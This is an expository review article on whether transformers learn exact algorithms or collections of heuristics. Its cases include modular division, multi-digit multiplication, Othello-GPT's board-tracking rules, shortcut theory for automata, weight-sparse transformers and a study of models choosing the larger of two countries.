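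Below the crossing, a model learns to divide before it would have had time to memorise the table, so its accuracy rises on both halves of the table together. Above the crossing, the model fits the training half first and generalises later. Storage capacity alone doesn't predict this delay. About 55,000 parameters would be enough to hold the labels for $p = 113$, but models with well over the necessary capacity can still generalise without a delay.

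Song and Ye counted a model size as consistently grokking if all ten runs, from different starting weights, showed a delay. Ranking the ten primes by measured crossing gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which consistent grokking began (a correlation of 0.988), although it typically began in models about a third smaller than the crossing. The two sizes are not independent, because $T_{\text{gen}}$ and the delay come from the same accuracy curves. Some delays were also tiny. For $p = 113$ and widths of 62 to 66, the shortest in ten runs was two or three epochs, or a few dozen training steps.

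With a larger prime, the table contains more information, so a model has to be larger before it memorises quickly. But larger models also generalise sooner, and more data speeds this up further. According to the fitted formulas, the memorisation and generalisation curves stop crossing at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), above which no model size should grok consistently. At primes of 193, 197 and 199, none of the widths tested showed a delay in all ten runs. The limit is approximate, since five models did show a delay in all ten runs at 173, 181 and 191. Even at 197, one width had a delay of an epoch or two in eight of ten runs, and consistent grokking returned when the training set shrank from 50% to 40% of the table.

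Larger models memorise faster because the same data fills a smaller share of their capacity. When the researchers plotted memorisation times for different datasets against that share, the times fell roughly on one curve. They suggest this may reflect less interference between examples. Less interference helped in the experiments with rare tasks, because a model that remembers one example can build on it when it sees the next.

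Over the fitted range, larger models both memorised and generalised in fewer epochs. The delay between the two appeared only because memorisation sped up more. At the largest widths, both slowed down at the fixed learning rate. Greater size would be a disadvantage mainly if training stopped as soon as the model fit its data.

### Size, depth and computing power

Larger models in the same family usually have more layers as well as more neurons per layer, and they use more computing power on the same text. The difference between Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B could come from any of these. The experiments above control for them to varying degrees:

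| Experiment | Range of sizes | Layers | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 regression tasks | 8 to 256 neurons | one shared layer | fresh examples from the same mixture |
| OLMo with injected tasks | 20 million to 4 billion parameters | 16 | same text in the same order |
| 500 parity tasks | 10 to 500 neurons | one hidden layer | fresh examples from the same mixture |
| Pythia models | 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, without embeddings | 6 to 32 | same 300 billion tokens |
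| Division modulo a prime | widths of 20 to 1,000 | 2 | same half of each table |

All the comparisons except the Pythia one vary width while keeping depth and data fixed, although the smallest OLMo model, with 4 million parameters, has only eight layers. A wider network still uses more compute per example, so the equal-compute comparison on OLMo is useful, but it covers only one task at one frequency.

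There is much less evidence on depth. Song and Ye tested networks with 2 to 10 layers and roughly equal parameter counts, but could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only two of 25 cases. These studies therefore support the claim that wider models learn more, but it is still unclear whether extra layers would help with long chains of carries, which a model may have to work out one after another.

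### When a larger model just has more heuristics

Whether extra width leads a model to learn an algorithm depends on what else it could learn to reduce the loss. Size should help most on tasks with few useful heuristics, such as parity or modular addition on arbitrary symbols, especially if those tasks are rare in training and more common ones have taken up the available neurons.

In ordinary addition, a complete carrying circuit competes with heuristics that already solve most sums. It helps only with the sums they get wrong, and each heuristic that a larger model adds reduces the number of those sums.

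The lookahead rule gives a rough sense of how slowly width might help. If each further digit of lookahead were a separate skill in the quantization model, with a tenth of the previous digit's benefit, and the exponent for Pythia applied, adding one digit would require a model $10^{1/1.083} \approx 8.4$ times as large and ten times as much data. Adding two digits would require about 70 times the parameters and 100 times the data. A model that learned a general carrying rule would gain all the digits at once, but learning skills in order of utility doesn't guarantee that the model would learn such a rule first.

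The few direct comparisons are consistent with this pessimistic view. Llama3-70B adds short numbers no better than Llama3-8B, and larger models trained directly on multi-digit multiplication still fail to learn it. A better test would plot errors against the length of the carry chain for models of different widths. If larger models only have more heuristics, their errors should still rise sharply, but at longer chains than in smaller models. A model that had learned to carry should show no sharp rise at any length.

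## The case that training gets stuck: multi-digit multiplication

A network can be large enough to carry out an algorithm and be trained on plenty of examples of it, yet still not learn it, because no series of small improvements leads from its starting weights to the algorithm. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained the same small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers in two ways. It got about 1% of new products right with ordinary training and all of them right with the other method. They think ordinary training ends in a local optimum, and that it does so in a larger model too.

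### Why the middle digits are hardest

Number the digits of the two factors from right to left, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, and the partial product $a_i b_j$ belongs in column $i+j$ of the answer. For column $k$,

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

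Here $s_k$ is the sum of the column's partial products and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the column before. Together they make the running sum $\hat{c}_k$. Its last digit is the answer digit $c_k$, and the rest is the next carry. For 647 × 286:

| Column $k$ | Partial products | $s_k$ | Carry in | $\hat{c}_k$ | $c_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×6 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 |
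| 2 | 7×2 + 4×8 + 6×6 | 82 | 8 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 4×2 + 6×8 | 56 | 9 | 65 | 5 |
| 4 | 6×2 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reading the last column upwards gives 185,042. The units digit depends only on the 7 and the 6. The leading digit depends in principle on all six digits of the factors, through the carries, but in practice a rough estimate is enough, and adding 1 to any of the four lower digits doesn't change it. Adding 1 to any of the six digits, however, changes the hundreds digit. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the four partial products in column 3 alone use all eight digits.

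Heuristics therefore work at both ends of the answer, like the range rule and the last-digit rule for addition. In the middle, partial information helps little, as with parity. Suppose a model has the carry and all but one of the partial products in a column, but no information about the missing one. The best guess is that the missing product ends in 0, which is right at most 27% of the time.

Adding the partial products in a column seems to be harder than computing them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that models with about 10.6 million parameters reliably learned the partial products, but failed when they had to add as many as nine terms without intermediate sums.

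### Taking the written steps away

A *chain of thought* is the working that a model writes out before its answer. It helps with multiplication because the model can add one partial product at a time and read its own intermediate results. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used such working only as a training aid. They first trained a model to write all the steps, then removed a few tokens of the working at a time, starting from the beginning, and continued training after each removal. By the end the model had to give the answer directly. They call this *implicit chain of thought*. With GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model of 117 million parameters, they obtained these accuracies:

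| Training | 4×4 digits | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit chain of thought | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| No steps at any point | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The method is fragile. On 7×7 products, training failed when 16 tokens of the intermediate steps were removed per epoch instead of eight, and removing the steps starting from the end gave much worse results. On 9×9 products, one of two runs that differed only in their random seed never recovered after the steps were gone. So the same network can succeed or fail at the same final task depending on how its training unfolds.

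*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a similar procedure on parity, where the intermediate steps are products of smaller groups of digits. One experiment uses 30 digits, 16 of which determine the answer. It has four training stages, the same as the number of levels in a tree that multiplies 16 digits in pairs. Direct training on a problem of this size would be extremely slow under the scaling that Barak and colleagues found. The proof depends on fixing some of the network's weights in advance, so it is a better explanation of the idea than of ordinary transformers.

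Bai and colleagues used the smallest transformer that could learn to multiply two four-digit numbers with implicit chain of thought. It had two layers with four attention heads each. They trained it with this method from random weights on 80,800 products, writing the units digits first so that carries moved in the same direction as the text. After 13 epochs, it got all 1,000 test products right. The same network got about 1% right when trained on the same products without the intermediate steps, as did a network with 12 layers and eight heads.

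The two-layer network can evidently hold a circuit for multiplying four-digit numbers, so a lack of neurons or layers can't be why ordinary training failed to produce one. The experiment also comes close to testing what happens when a model is given a correct circuit and then trained in the ordinary way. The working for a 4×4 product takes about 46 tokens, and training removes eight of them per epoch, so none are left after six epochs. From then on, the model trained on the same inputs and answers, with the same loss, as the network that failed, yet it reached and kept perfect accuracy. This favours the explanation that training gets stuck over the idea that heuristics suit the network better, but the evidence covers only a few epochs and a network with nothing else to learn.

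### How the successful model multiplies

A transformer can attend only to tokens it has already read, so it can combine two digits as soon as it has read both. In the successful model, each first-layer head attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about that pair at the current position. Bai and colleagues describe this as caching the partial product. When the model later produces an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the few positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit.

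The digit $c_2$, for example, depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$, $a_0b_2$ and the carry. One first-layer head at the position of $b_2$ attends to $a_1$ and $b_1$, and another attends to $a_0$ and $b_2$. Other positions hold $a_2b_0$ and the pairs that determine the carry. Two second-layer heads then collect information from these positions. The researchers reconstructed a similar tree for all eight digits of the answer.

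They also changed one digit of a factor at a time in both models and measured the effect on the logits of each answer digit. In the successful model, the lower digits of the factors affected the middle digits of the answer as they should, but this effect was largely missing in the other model. A linear probe recovered the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ much more accurately from the successful model. Its representations of the digits also followed waves like those in the Clock algorithm, with the even and odd digits on two parallel pentagons. For the digits' starting vectors, these waves account for 84% of the variation, but the same number of waves would account for about 56% of the variation in random numbers, so the fit is less striking than it looks.

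This is only part of a circuit. The attention patterns show which digits the model brings together, but the researchers did not trace how it then adds the partial products and carries.

### A loss on the running sum

During ordinary training, the network learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ almost at once, and $c_2$ some time later. The loss on $c_3$ to $c_6$ levelled off and stayed there in both the two-layer and the 12-layer network. The model still got about 81% of individual digits right. If this figure covers only the eight answer digits, and the four outer ones were always right, the middle four must have been right about 62% of the time on average, far more often than by chance. The model would then have learned a partial solution, probably with most of its errors in one or two digits that it almost never got right.

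If the missing ingredient is the running sum, teaching the model to compute it should be enough. Bai and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. $z_k^h$ is a linear readout's estimate of the running sum, based on the output of head $h$ in the second layer. With this *auxiliary loss*, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without being given any written working. It again learned the outer digits first, but then worked inwards and learned $c_5$ last. Its attention formed a similar tree, and one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

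The new term helps because it gives partial credit. If the true running sum is 90, the term penalizes an estimate of 85 less than one of 45, although both give the wrong digit. The ordinary loss treats the digit as either right or wrong, so it provides a much weaker signal for improving a poor estimate. Writing such a term, however, requires already knowing the algorithm, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge when they call their remedy specific to the task.

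### Stuck or just slow

A flat loss doesn't prove that training has reached a local optimum, as the hidden progress on parity showed. Bai and colleagues report the loss and gradient size for each digit, but neither is enough to distinguish a local optimum from a plateau with a very slight slope. Both of their remedies would work in either case, because extra information about the intermediate steps would also shorten a long plateau.

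The researchers' probe could help to settle whether the network makes hidden progress while the loss stays flat. It would be making such progress if the probe's error in reading out the running sum fell from checkpoint to checkpoint. The researchers ran the probe on the trained models but not on checkpoints from earlier in training.

They did continue ordinary training from 13 epochs to 60, well past the point where accuracy levelled off, and saw no improvement. If they kept the batch size of 32 that Deng and colleagues used, 60 epochs is about 150,000 steps. That makes quick success unlikely, but Zhao and colleagues trained some of their addition models for more than two million steps. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), which covers multiplication by a single digit, the losses on different subtasks all started high and then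 fell one after another, so a digit whose loss is still flat may just come later in the order.

Bai and colleagues report no runs with different strengths of weight decay. This omission matters less here because their network got only about 1% of its training products right. It therefore had no memorised solution for weight decay to remove, as the usual account of grokking requires.

The number of examples is a bigger gap. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and the training set contained 0.1% of them. When Deng and colleagues used ordinary training on GPT-2 Small with ten times as many products, it reached 29% accuracy. That model was also pretrained, so the extra examples alone can't be credited with the improvement. But ordinary training can clearly exceed 1% accuracy on this task.

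### Ordinary training that succeeds

Two years earlier, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, taught a transformer to multiply without written steps or an auxiliary loss. They trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights for 300 epochs on 300,000 products of one- to five-digit numbers. They varied only how the numbers were written. One format added zeros in front of shorter numbers so that every factor had five digits and every product ten. Another reversed the digits of the product.

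| Format | 4×4 digits | 5×5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8% | 1% |
| Product reversed | 28% | 2% |
| Zeros added | 73% | 59% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

With both changes and longer numbers in training, the same kind of network was almost perfect on factors of up to 12 digits.

The model did not need many hard examples for this. Because Shen and colleagues drew the length of each factor at random, only about 12,000 of the 300,000 products had two four-digit factors, far fewer than the 80,800 in Bai and colleagues' training set. The others were mostly easier. For example, when a two-digit number is multiplied by a three-digit number, column 3 contains one partial product instead of the four in a 4×4 product. Adding zeros gives that partial product the same place in the text as in a longer problem, so the model can learn the columns a little at a time and reuse what it has learned. Shorter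 products may provide the partial credit that is missing from a training set of only 4×4 products.

This is strong evidence against the view that gradient descent on ordinary examples cannot find the circuit. It is compatible with the narrower claim that training on hard examples alone gets stuck, but doesn't prove it. Shen and colleagues' network was also larger and saw about 90 million examples, counting repeats, compared with fewer than five million in 60 epochs of Bai and colleagues' run. Training a network the size of Shen and colleagues' for as long on 4×4 problems alone would show how much the easy examples matter.

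*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) used a similar combination of remedies: reversed answers, a larger share of simple examples, and more layers to handle the intermediate steps. According to a later paper, this raised accuracy on 5×5-digit products from 0% to 99.9%. Because the remedies included more layers, the result also gives some support to the model-size explanation.

### The two-billion-parameter model

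To show that size doesn't help, Bai and colleagues cite their 12-layer run and an earlier study in which, they write, fine-tuning a model with two billion parameters "still plateaus at 95% accuracy". The study is by Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator*, and it points the other way. They trained their MathGLM models from scratch on 50 million arithmetic expressions, mostly with numbers of up to five digits. The models wrote out steps for expressions with several operations, but answered a single product such as 1234 × 7809 directly. On single products they scored as follows:

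| Parameters | Layers | Width | 4-digit products | 5-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 15 | 256 | 79.7% | 41.6% |
| 100 million | 35 | 512 | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| 500 million | 40 | 1,024 | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| 2 billion | 40 | 2,048 | 94.9% | 89.9% |

The 95% is the accuracy of the largest model in this table, and accuracy rises with every increase in size. The two largest models have the same number of layers and the same training data, though the larger one trained for 15% more steps. Doubling the width cut the errors on five-digit products from 40% to 10%. More data also helped across all the arithmetic tasks tested, especially in the larger models.

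Even the smallest model got about 80% of four-digit products right. So a small network trained directly on answers can do far better than 1% if it has enough varied examples, and a larger one does better still. Yang and colleagues did not examine the internals of their models, so the 95% could reflect either an imprecise algorithm or a very good set of heuristics. Either way, the main evidence that larger models fail at multiplication under ordinary training is now one 12-layer network trained on 80,800 examples.

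### Is the layout to blame?

Wei (2026) raises a more radical objection in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, where an answer digit depends on digits far away in the text. Wei replies that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line and giving the model a fixed number of layers. Long multiplication on paper uses only neighbouring digits at each step.

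To demonstrate this, Wei puts all the partial products of two binary numbers into a grid. At each step, the numbers outside the first column move one row down and one column to the left, which brings together those that belong in the same column of the answer. In the first column, each number keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four partial products are 1, and the first column changes like this:

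$$(1,1,0,0) \to (1,2,1,0) \to (1,0,2,0) \to (1,0,0,1)$$

The result is 9, written with the units first. Wei trained a *neural cellular automaton*, a small network that updates every cell from the cell and its eight neighbours, to perform one such step. The network had 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When Wei applied it repeatedly, it got every tested product right, including products of 4,096-bit numbers.

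This shows how simple the algorithm is, but it explains much less about why training fails to find it. The grid already contains the partial products, so the network only has to add them. Wei also trained the network to predict each next grid from intermediate grids produced by the true algorithm. That is a more complete form of the help that implicit chain of thought and the auxiliary loss provide. Transformers given the same grid and the same training predicted single steps perfectly, but made errors when they had to repeat those steps on numbers longer than those in training. Wei treats layout and architecture as inseparable, so the experiment can't show that the layout alone was the problem. Shen and colleagues' padding is better evidence that layout matters, because it changed how they wrote the numbers without changing the network.

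Among Wei's smaller networks, three of ten runs with 81 parameters learned a rule that worked at every length, as did nine of ten with 161 parameters and all ten with 321. The smallest network was therefore large enough to hold the rule, but training usually did not find it. Bai and colleagues showed that a small network can hold a circuit, which rules out a shortage of capacity, but extra parameters may still make training less likely to get stuck.

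### Large models without written steps

General-purpose models have become much better at multiplying without written steps. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 4% of 4×4-digit products right under this condition. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 newer models in July 2026 by making them begin their reply with the answer. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, got 90.6% of four-digit products right after seeing ten solved examples.

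These results are evidence against a barrier at four digits that neither more training nor greater size can overcome. They don't show whether training or size made the difference, because the newer models differ from GPT-4 in size, amount of training and training data. Worked multiplications in the newer models' data could also have provided some of the partial credit that Bai and colleagues' network lacked. Qwen3.5-397B still gets almost one in ten four-digit products wrong, so it either has not learned an exact procedure or does not carry one out reliably.

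## The case that heuristics suit the network better

A bag of heuristics may be close to the best solution available to a transformer with a fixed number of layers, in which case training isn't stuck. On this view, column addition looks simple because people work through it one step at a time. A network that has to do everything in a few layers of parallel computation would gain little from copying this method.

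### Local rules in Othello-GPT

The main example comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a variant of GPT to predict legal moves, to find out whether such a network memorises surface statistics or represents the process that generates the moves. Two players place pieces on an 8×8 board. A move is legal if the new piece and one of the player's existing pieces enclose an unbroken line of the opponent's pieces, which then flip to the player's colour.

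Othello-GPT has eight layers and 25 million parameters. It was trained on the move lists of random legal games, and its input never included the board. Linear probes on its later layers can still classify each square as empty, occupied by the player about to move, or occupied by the opponent. When researchers edit this internal board, the model's predictions change to moves that would be legal on the edited board. Its top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

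The internal board could come from an algorithm that replays the game or from many partial rules. Researchers who analysed the model in 2024 found mostly partial rules. Their *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* works through one of them. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer shifts the model's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. A neuron in the first layer suppresses the second-layer neuron if B4 is still empty.

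This is often right, because enclosing B4 and C4 between A4 and D4 is one way to make the move legal. But another line may have made the move legal, in which case B4 and C4 may not have flipped. The neuron activates anyway, and later layers have to correct the estimate. The neuron also applies its rule only to these squares and does nothing for the same situation one row down, whereas a programmer would write one rule for flipping a line and use it everywhere.

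Finding one rule doesn't show that the model works out the whole board with similar rules. The group's broader evidence is that the model's estimate for a square often swings back and forth over the first few layers, as it would if many approximate rules gave conflicting answers.

The model uses more exact rules to get from the board to the legal moves. A move can be legal through any of 1,036 patterns, each consisting of an empty square, a direction and a number of enclosed pieces. For about three-quarters of these patterns, the group found a neuron in the later layers that detects a small set including that pattern, all permitting the same move, with almost no misses or false alarms. Switching off such neurons in the middle and later layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised the matching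 move's probability by 15%. The researchers suspect that this layer evens out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

They thought Othello-GPT was probably a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single succinct algorithm. They also worried that the model was much too large for the game, which gave it room for rules that a smaller network might have to replace with something more general.

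### Sixty moves in eight layers

The pieces a move flips depend on the colours already on the board, which depend on earlier flips. Replaying a game therefore takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers.

The model processes every earlier move, but it can't use the finished board after move 30 as its starting point for move 31. That board is complete only in the late layers, and attention can read only what earlier layers have computed at other positions. By the time the board is available, the model should have almost finished the next one too. It therefore has to start from half-finished boards, which are probably but not certainly right.

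In the online discussion of these findings, one commenter proposed looking for grokking by training a narrower network on a small, varied set of games and seeing whether it generalised later in training. Othello-GPT had ample parameters and data but still lacked the algorithm, perhaps because it was wide and shallow. Another commenter replied that Othello-GPT is probably close to the best its architecture allows. Even a general rule for flipping lines would have to run at every square in the same pass, and repeating it everywhere isn't obviously more efficient than having a specific rule for each place.

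Neither side had run the experiment. The reply has the better argument about Othello-GPT, because the model already works almost perfectly on new games and so lacks the gap between training and test accuracy that grokking closes. A network trained on less data might have such a gap, but a delayed switch in that network wouldn't show that the original would switch with more training.

The 1,036 patterns also make it harder to distinguish heuristics from an algorithm. A program can generate all of them with three nested loops, over the squares, the eight directions and the number of enclosed pieces. If a computer ran all these checks at once, they would look like a thousand unrelated local rules, but together they would be an exact algorithm for an 8×8 board. So local rules make a network's circuit incorrect only if they are also incomplete or inexact. By this standard, the part of Othello-GPT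 that finds legal moves comes fairly close to a correct circuit, while the part that reconstructs the board relies on rules that misfire.

### A failed test of the flipping rules

A later bachelor's thesis project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested whether individual neurons implement such rules. It first examined the attention heads, most of which read either one player's moves or the other's. They seem to copy each square's colour from the model's half-finished boards at earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. A simplified version of this mechanism agreed with the real attention output on 82% of occupied squares. Averaging over several earlier boards lets the model correct a mistake in one of them, which is useful if it can't read a finished board.

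After attention has copied the old colours, the MLPs have to flip the right pieces. The author defined a flipping rule by the square where the line ends, its direction and the number of pieces to flip, and used neurons' average activations to match them to rules. For each move, the author then switched off every MLP neuron in a layer except those whose rules applied. If these neurons did the flipping, the layer should still have flipped the right pieces. But layers did no better than with all their neurons switched off, except for later layers, where so many neurons matched the rules that many stayed on.

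The author calls this "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons perform interpretable rules, and adds that the test covered a narrow set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug. The test was also harsh, because its list left out rules that don't check colours, such as the A4 rule, and because approximate rules need other neurons to correct them. Nikankin and colleagues did the reverse with arithmetic. They switched off the matching neurons and left the rest in place, which shows whether the matching neurons are needed but not whether they are enough. The author's result therefore counts mainly against the idea that each neuron performs one rule. The network could still use many overlapping rules, but that is harder to distinguish from an algorithm spread over many neurons.

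### How a few layers can replace many steps

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, provide a theory of what a shallow network can do with a step-by-step procedure. They study machines with a finite set of states $Q$, where each input $\sigma_t$ changes the state according to a fixed rule:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

For example, a walker in a three-square corridor moves one square left or right at each step unless a wall is in the way. Starting from square 1, the moves right, right, left, right take the walker to squares 2, 3, 2 and 3. A parallel method can find the final square in two rounds instead of following all four steps. In the first round, it combines the first two moves into a function that leads from any square to 3, and the last two into a function that leads from 1 or 2 to 2, and from 3 to 3. In the second round, it applies the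 second function to the result of the first, which gives 3.

Each round halves the number of functions left to combine, so 100 inputs take seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any such machine on $T$ inputs with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. They call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a *shortcut*. Many machines have even shorter shortcuts, whose number of layers doesn't depend on $T$. For parity, attention can count the 1s in a single layer, and the MLP then computes whether the count is odd. But other machines, such as one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, have no constant-depth shortcut unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

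These shortcuts are exact, so having few layers doesn't by itself force a network to use heuristics. But the general construction needs a network whose width grows with the number of states. Sixty Othello moves would take only six rounds, but each of the board's 64 squares can be empty, black or white, which gives $3^{64}$, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$, states. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an exact method of tracking the board fits into Othello-GPT. An exact method that exploits the structure of the game and fits in a smaller network may exist, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

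### Where the shortcuts break

To see whether training finds shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For each machine, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell again as it continued. The researchers don't claim that the networks learned the constructions in their proofs, although some attention patterns in a network trained on the corridor task matched them.

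The same networks did worse on unusual inputs. On parity, accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, and fell sharply on sequences longer than 100, probably because the MLP had learned which counts are odd only for the counts it had seen. A million random strings of 100 digits probably include none with 75 or more 1s, so training gives the network almost no information about how to handle such a count. A recurrent network, which updates a single state at each step, solved all these cases because it never needs the count.

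The count is part of an exact shortcut, but a network that learns it from limited data ends up with a heuristic that works on common inputs. Extra examples with rare counts could plausibly correct errors within the range they cover, as the undertraining explanation predicts, but wouldn't help with still longer sequences. The researchers did get transformers to generalise by having them write out each intermediate state and favour recent tokens when attending. This gives the network as many steps as the input has, but makes computation much slower.

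Addition is an easy case for this theory. A column passes on a carry from further right only when its digits add up to exactly 9, which is when the lookahead rule has to guess. The carry into any column therefore depends on the nearest column to the right that doesn't add up to 9, and attention can select that column directly instead of working through the columns one by one.

A shallow transformer can therefore hold an exact circuit for adding numbers of any fixed length. This rules out the strongest version of the view for addition, since the models that look only one digit ahead aren't at the limit of what their architecture can do. The weaker version is still possible, because a circuit that handles every chain of carries may need more weights and neurons than the reduction in loss on the sums in ordinary text justifies.

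### Forcing most weights to zero

If ordinary training favours sprawling solutions, training under a different pressure should produce different circuits. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reported an OpenAI experiment of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

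The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices between two completions, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given accuracy while the rest of the model was fixed at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, or dense, model with the same loss on code.

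Some of the circuits that language models learn look like proper algorithms. One model closes strings with a circuit of 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another registers its type, then an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another model tracks whether a variable is a set or a string by copying the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, then using the name to find that place again later.

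The circuit for closing lists is just as simple but incorrect. It must predict one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to find inputs that the model would get wrong. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment made it close a flat list twice, and a very long nested list diluted the average until it predicted only one bracket. So pressure towards simple circuits can just as well produce a simple heuristic.

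### Missing pressure or high cost

The sparse and dense models in the size comparison had the same loss, so models with simpler circuits can predict equally well. This suggests that ordinary training lacks the pressure to find those circuits. Weight decay doesn't provide it, because it penalises the size of the weights and not their number. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and a later neuron must receive it at full strength, the later neuron can read it through a single weight of 1, with a squared norm of 1, or through 100 weights of 0.01, with a squared norm of 0.01. Weight decay therefore favours the spread-out version for this readout.

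But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed simplified its circuits but worsened its predictions. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, so simple circuits seem to require a much larger network with more possible connections. Some of the extra computation comes from the method rather than the circuits themselves. The researchers report that many neurons become permanently inactive during training, and current hardware is poorly suited to matrices of mostly zeros. They expect improvements but think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

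The two readings are compatible. Ordinary training doesn't reward simple circuits, and at present a model that has them predicts worse for the same computing power, so a developer with a fixed budget has reason to prefer the dense model. This doesn't show that *correct* circuits need as much extra computing power, because sparsity selects for few connections and not for the right answer on every input. The three circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand deal with quotation marks, brackets and variable types, so they provide no direct evidence about how much computing power a correct circuit for carrying would need.

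Dense models may also contain the same simple circuits in a spread-out form. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. If the same were true of arithmetic, some of what looks like a bag of heuristics could be one circuit spread across many neurons. The evidence is preliminary, and the researchers had trained the sparse model to imitate the dense one, so some of the similarity comes from that training.

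## More training or a larger model: the entity comparison study

Most of the experiments so far change either the training or the size of the model. Chan and colleagues studied both using one simple task, naming the larger of two countries. They trained small models on different amounts of comparison data, then examined checkpoints of four much larger models of different sizes. A model can solve the task by comparing the two countries' areas, or it can use one of two shortcuts. The three methods often give different answers.

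### Three ways to choose a country

A typical prompt is "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but France appears about 212 million times in the large models' training text and Brazil only 67 million times. A model that chooses the more frequent name, or always chooses the first name, therefore answers France, and only a model that uses the areas answers Brazil.

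The frequency shortcut works fairly well because large countries tend to get more mentions. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between mentions and area is 0.62. If both roughly follow a bell curve on that scale, the country with more mentions is larger in about 71% of pairs. The position shortcut, always choosing the first name, is right exactly half the time because the test includes every pair in both orders.

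To find out which method a checkpoint uses, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the model's choice, whether or not that choice is right:

$$P(\text{first name}) = \sigma\left(b + w_n \log\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_v \log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $n_1$ and $n_2$ count how often each country has been mentioned up to that point in training, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the countries' areas. The constant $b$ is the model's bias toward the first name. Swapping France and Brazil in the prompt reverses the sign of both logarithms but leaves $b$ unchanged, which separates the effect of position from those of mentions and area. The researchers also tried many other features, including population and GDP as possible stand-ins for area, but mentions, area and position gave the best fit.

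They then removed one feature at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. For example, if the regression predicts 85% of the choices with the areas and 67% without them, the drop for areas is 18 points. The drop understates the influence of both mentions and areas, because the regression can partly make up for losing one by using the other. Small drops are also unreliable. During OLMo-2 1B's first 1,000 training steps, the true values had the largest drop on two tasks that the model does badly at even after full training. The researchers attributed this to noise.

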